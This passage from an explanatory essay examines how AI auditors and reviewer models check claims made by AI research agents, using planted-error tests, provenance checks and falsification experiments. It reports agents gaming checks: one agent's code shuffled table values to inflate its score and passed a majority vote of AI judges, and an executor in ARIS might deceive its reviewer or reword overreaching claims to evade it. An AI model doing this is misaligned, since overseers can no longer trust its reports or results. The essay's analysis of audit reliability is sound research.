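Yang and colleagues don't generalise from this run, and they outline a proper test as future work. It would use at least 12 paper drafts and compare three kinds of reviewer, each given the same amount of computation: one model reviewing its own work, two copies of one model working as a pair, and a pair of models from different families. Three people would rate the results without knowing which reviewer was which.

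### Fifty claims, half of them altered

Queen and colleagues have better measurements of how well AI auditors detect errors. They took 50 claims from each of three reports on classifying variable stars. One report came from their own system, DiscoveryAgent, one from Kosmos, and one from an ordinary coding agent that they repeatedly prompted to continue. They had Claude models alter 25 of the claims in each set to make the results look better, and repeated this with five different selections of claims.

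Three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, then acted as auditors. Each read the 50 claims alongside the agent's files and labelled every claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. An altered claim counted as caught only if the auditor labelled it "misrepresented".

On DiscoveryAgent's files, Sol had an F1 score of 0.965, and Terra and Luna scored nearly as high. An auditor that caught 24 of the 25 altered claims and raised one false alarm would score 0.96. All three did worse on the files from Kosmos and the coding agent, where Terra and Luna lost more accuracy than Sol.

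Without any files to check claims against, Sol scored between 0.14 and 0.32, depending on the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so these low scores mainly show that Sol flagged few claims. If at least half its flags were right, it caught between two and six of the 25.

The organisation of the files affected whether auditors caught the alterations. In the Kosmos report, the alteration lowered the reported rate of confusion between two rare kinds of star from 43% to 34%. Auditors caught this in only five of nine audits, because the true figure was buried in a notebook's output and missing from the main results table. In the coding agent's report, the alteration deleted a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

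DiscoveryAgent stores a separate record for each query, which probably made its claims easier to check. But the test used only one run of each agent, so it compares three particular sets of files. The altered claims also differed in difficulty, but DiscoveryAgent still led after Queen and colleagues adjusted for difficulty ratings from other models.

### Does the test say anything about inference?

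Six of the eight kinds of alteration changed something that could be checked against a file: a number, the size of an effect, a sample size, a significance level, or the description of a method or validation procedure. The other two, strengthening the interpretation of a result and removing a limitation, are closer to overreach. The overall score combines all eight, so it mostly measures how well auditors detect claims that contradict the record.

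The scoring also assumes that every unaltered claim is correct. If a conclusion in DiscoveryAgent's original report went too far, an auditor who objected to it would lose marks for a false alarm. Sol's F1 score of 0.965 means that it objected to at most about two of the 25 unaltered claims in an average trial. The test can't show whether nearly all the original claims were sound or Sol missed their overreach. Queen and colleagues say that the test doesn't measure scientific correctness.

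Their study with human reviewers has the same limitation. The four reviewers who had an AI auditor reported 33 problems, of which 14 matched a planted error. The other 19 could be false alarms or real faults in the original paper. The comparison group also had to work without any AI tools, so the study can't separate the effect of the fuller record from the effect of having an assistant to search it.

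A test of inference would have to keep every number and method description correct and change only the conclusion. In the classifier example, all auditors could receive the same files, but half would read that the new term "gave higher accuracy in one run" and half that it "improves image classifiers". Experts would have to agree in advance on which conclusions the files supported. The Kosmos evaluation shows that experts can grade interpretations while assuming that the underlying results are correct. The test should also include conclusions weaker than the results support, because otherwise an auditor could score well by objecting to every confident sentence.

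Models can sometimes recognize when a conclusion goes beyond its results. The TabPFN agent's own reviewer noticed from the PDF alone that six failed signals didn't show that all such signals would fail. But one example doesn't establish how often auditors catch such errors, and a score of 0.965 on altered claims is a poor guide to that rate.

### Chains of evidence that stop before the conclusion

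ScientistOne, a research agent from Google, uses a standard called chain of evidence, which requires every claim to be traceable to a source through recorded steps. *ScientistOne* distinguishes claims about other papers, numbers, methods and conclusions, and requires a conclusion to follow from the other claims by "verifiable reasoning".

Before writing the paper, ScientistOne makes an outline in which each factual claim has a tag pointing to a log line, score file, citation or ablation. A program checks the tags, and a critic then looks for problems that the program can't detect, including overclaims, missing comparisons and unfair baselines. The agent drops or weakens claims until the checks find no more problems or further rounds bring no improvement. After the agent writes the paper, another verifier checks the sentences, because paraphrasing can introduce new errors.

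This last verifier has procedures for checking numbers, citations and methods, but not conclusions. The audit that the developers used to compare ScientistOne with four other agents also doesn't check whether conclusions follow from the results. It reruns the code, looks for violations of the task rules, looks up the references and compares the described method with the code. ScientistOne did best overall, with all 12 of its testable scores reproduced and no invented references among 337.

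An AI reviewer gave three ScientistOne papers on the same task overall scores of 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. According to *ScientistOne*, the rejected papers contained exaggerations, such as "near-optimal", that the verifier couldn't test as numbers, while the accepted ones drew more careful conclusions from the same data.

The paper about ScientistOne makes an overreaching claim itself. It states that every agent it tested at least matched human experts on all five tasks. But on a task about cutting the cost of cloud data transfers, the human solution cost 626.24, while those of three agents cost 627.11, 690.37 and 734.28. The claim is true of ScientistOne itself. The paper could still pass all four checks, because the numbers reported alongside the false claim are accurate.

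XCIENTIST, the system with validation contracts, does audit conclusions. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* checks whether completed experiments support each claim's explanation, scope and certainty. Its counts for four systems add up to seven confirmed mismatches among 308 such claims, with another 59 that the auditors couldn't verify. That seems low next to AutoResearchEval, where the judge found unsupported conclusions in 77.5% of runs. The rates differ partly because one counts claims and the other counts runs. The seven mismatches were spread over six of the twelve sets of project records. The AutoResearchEval judge also had instructions to find many problems.

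XCIENTIST must run a matched comparison with a component turned off before claiming that the component helps. Having a switch that turns it off isn't enough. Its memory system for language-model agents raised a measure of answer quality from 0.306 to 0.391, but some of the comparisons were missing, so the evidence supports a claim about the whole system but not about each part.

### When no existing file can decide

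Sometimes the reviewer needs evidence that the agent never collected. As *Autonomous Research Agents* points out, releasing code and results doesn't show that the experiment could have proved the hypothesis wrong.

For the classifier, different questions need different evidence:

| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the run with seed 0 score 81.2%? | The log |
| Was it the best of several runs? | A complete list of runs, if one exists |
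| Could the choice of test images explain the gap? | A new calculation from the saved predictions |
| Would the lead survive other seeds? | New training runs |
| Did the term cause the gain, or did longer training? | A baseline run with the same training time |
| Does the term help on other datasets? | Runs on those datasets |

One way to find out whether the files are enough is to write down two explanations for the result and ask whether the files would look any different. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

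P(result | the term works) / P(result | the term does nothing)

Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is again 0.8 points, and "works" means a true gain of exactly 1.1 points, the assumption that makes the ratio largest. If one run of each version shows a lead of 1.1 points, the ratio is about 1.6, which should barely change anyone's mind. If five runs of each show the same average lead, the ratio is about 11.

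If the new method had trained for twice as many steps as the baseline, the two explanations, a better method and longer training, might predict exactly the same scores. The ratio would then be 1, and spending more time reading the logs would not change it.

A new experiment isn't necessary if the existing files support a narrower claim that is still worth making.

### Experiments designed to break a claim

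In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that agents should routinely try to refute their own claims. To show how easily an agent can produce whatever result someone wants, they gave two agents data from the same US health survey. One had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood had fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no link. Both could vary which people to include, how to weight them and what to adjust for, as long as their choices were defensible.

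Both agents succeeded. The first estimated a change of −0.045 points on a depression questionnaire for every extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (95% interval −0.068 to −0.023). The second reported its result per 1 nmol/L, which converts to +0.005 points per 10 nmol/L (interval −0.050 to +0.060).

The numbers are compatible, although Fa and Culjak call the conclusions conflicting. The second interval includes the first estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the first agent's effect. That effect is also tiny on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The experiment still shows that an agent can reach either conclusion from the same dataset without inventing anything, and a reviewer who saw only one of the papers would have little reason to object.

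More analysis of the same survey can't establish whether vitamin D affects mood, because people with more of it may differ in other ways. Establishing this would take an experiment that gives vitamin D to some people and not to others. Fa and Culjak therefore think that findings without such an experiment should count as hypotheses, and that each should come with the agent's best attempt to refute it.

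POPPER, an agent by Huang and colleagues, designs a series of tests for a hypothesis while limiting the rate of false positives. It performed about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in much less time, but it works only with existing databases. Machine-learning agents have an advantage because their experiments are programs, so they can run new ones.

*AIGS* (2024) already described a "FalsificationAgent" that finds the consecutive versions of a method whose performance differs most, proposes a cause for the difference, and runs an ablation to test it. Choosing the largest difference makes the agent more likely to pick a lucky run, so it helps that it repeats both the baseline and the ablation several times.

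Asking for the "best attempt" lets the agent choose a test that its claim is almost sure to pass. It would be better if the reviewer chose the test and the agent wrote down beforehand which result would count against the claim. For example, if the classifier's new term works by curbing overconfidence, it should do little on a dataset where the classifier is already cautious. A large gain in accuracy there would be evidence against that explanation.

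### Shared blind spots

ARIS depends on its two models making different mistakes. The developers state on the project page that Claude and GPT share neither training data nor blind spots. This is surely too strong, because both learned from much of the same public text. Yang and colleagues claim only that mixing models can make criticism more varied, and they acknowledge that their overnight run doesn't show that reviewers from a different model family are better.

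How much a second reviewer helps depends on how often both miss the same things. If each misses a share *p* of the overreaching claims, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both will miss

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each reviewer's miss rate *p* is 20%, two independent reviewers would both miss 4% of the claims. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, they would both miss 12%, and with perfect correlation the second reviewer would add nothing.

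Nobody seems to know how strongly models correlate in which overreaching claims they miss. In AutoResearchEval, eight models from several companies drew unsupported conclusions at nearly the same rate, which is some reason to worry that they share blind spots. But a model may recognise a fault in someone else's paper that it commits in its own. Planting overreaching conclusions in papers and comparing which ones each model missed would measure the correlation directly.

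A new experiment is the best available safeguard against blind spots that models share, because the models' opinions can't change a training run's score. The models can still overlook the need for the experiment, so a person should probably review the design. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, a set of Stanford slides, divides the work this way, with machines rerunning code, comparing budgets and running stress tests, and people deciding whether the design was adequate.

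### False alarms

Half of the claims in the DiscoveryAgent test were altered, but the share of claims that overreach in real papers is presumably smaller, which makes a larger share of an auditor's flags wrong. Suppose an auditor catches 96% of overreaching claims and wrongly flags 4% of sound ones, roughly as Sol did on DiscoveryAgent's files. If five claims in a hundred overreach, it will flag about 4.8 of those and 3.8 of the sound ones, so nearly half of its flags will be wrong.

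ScientistOne's provenance check had this problem. It flagged 12 of 639 numerical claims, but at most two to four of the 12 were genuine mismatches. In one false alarm, it treated the "80GB" in a GPU description as an experimental result. People reviewed 20 of the automated verdicts in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* and changed six, all to "supported". The reviewers sometimes had evidence that the automated auditor lacked, so not all of the six original verdicts were errors of judgement.

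The usual response is to have someone check each flag before acting on it. In the DiscoveryAgent study, one reviewer pointed to a figure that explained an apparent inconsistency, and the AI auditor withdrew its objection. This is encouraging if auditors also keep correct objections when someone pushes back.

A majority vote can miss problems that some judges notice. ScientistOne's audit used five AI judges to look for code that exploited the scoring program. In one paper by another agent, the code shuffled values within rows of a table to inflate its score, the same trick that the judges had caught elsewhere. Only two of the five objected, so the paper passed. A lower threshold would have caught it but would also have produced more false alarms.

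### Writing for the auditor

Yang and colleagues warn that an executor trying to raise its score quickly will deceive the reviewer in various ways. They don't say how often this happened. The loop creates an incentive for this because it ends when the score reaches 6 out of 10 and no critical objections remain.

An executor can also satisfy the auditor without deceiving it about any fact. If the auditor looks for the words "comprehensive" and "robust", the executor can delete them and keep a claim that is just as broad, such as "improves image classifiers". Rewording is a good response only if it narrows the claim rather than just making the overreach harder to find. This distinction matters a lot because ARIS gives rewording priority over new experiments when either could answer an objection.

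ARIS can also propose changes to its own instructions, based partly on where review scores stop rising. A reviewer model rates the proposals, and the user decides whether to adopt them. Over time, the whole system could drift towards whatever that reviewer rates highly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk for individual papers.

Some of ARIS's safeguards address this. The executor has an explicit rule against hiding weaknesses, new conversations prevent it from gradually persuading the reviewer through repeated exchanges, and at the strictest setting the reviewer reads the whole repository itself. A later addition, the *integrity-forensics skill*, runs a separate audit and turns its findings into a list of obligations that the executor can add to but not erase. The skill's instructions describe this as "not a polish loop". Another option would be to use one auditor only once, at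 the end, so that the executor has no chance to learn what that auditor overlooks. A sealed test set similarly prevents the executor from choosing a version that scored well by luck.

### Cost

Fa and Culjak argue that the effort involved is no longer a good excuse for skipping attempts at refutation. Researchers used to skip them because each took time that they could have spent writing the paper. An agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can produce the most relevant objections just as easily.

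This is convincing for a new calculation on old data, but training runs still cost money. ARIS skips any experiment that needs more than four GPU-hours and leaves it for a person to follow up. One run in the SDPO experiments took about 24 GPU-hours, so ARIS would not have added even one seed on its own. ARIS's most thorough setting also costs roughly five to eight times as much as its default.

Human attention may be the tighter limit. The reviewers in the DiscoveryAgent study had a paper with 36 planted errors, and even those with an AI auditor found an average of only 3.5 in an hour. If those errors are typical, nobody will check every claim in a long paper by hand. But most papers have only a few headline claims, and a reviewer could start with those. For the classifier, that means checking one sentence in the abstract and doing eight more training runs.
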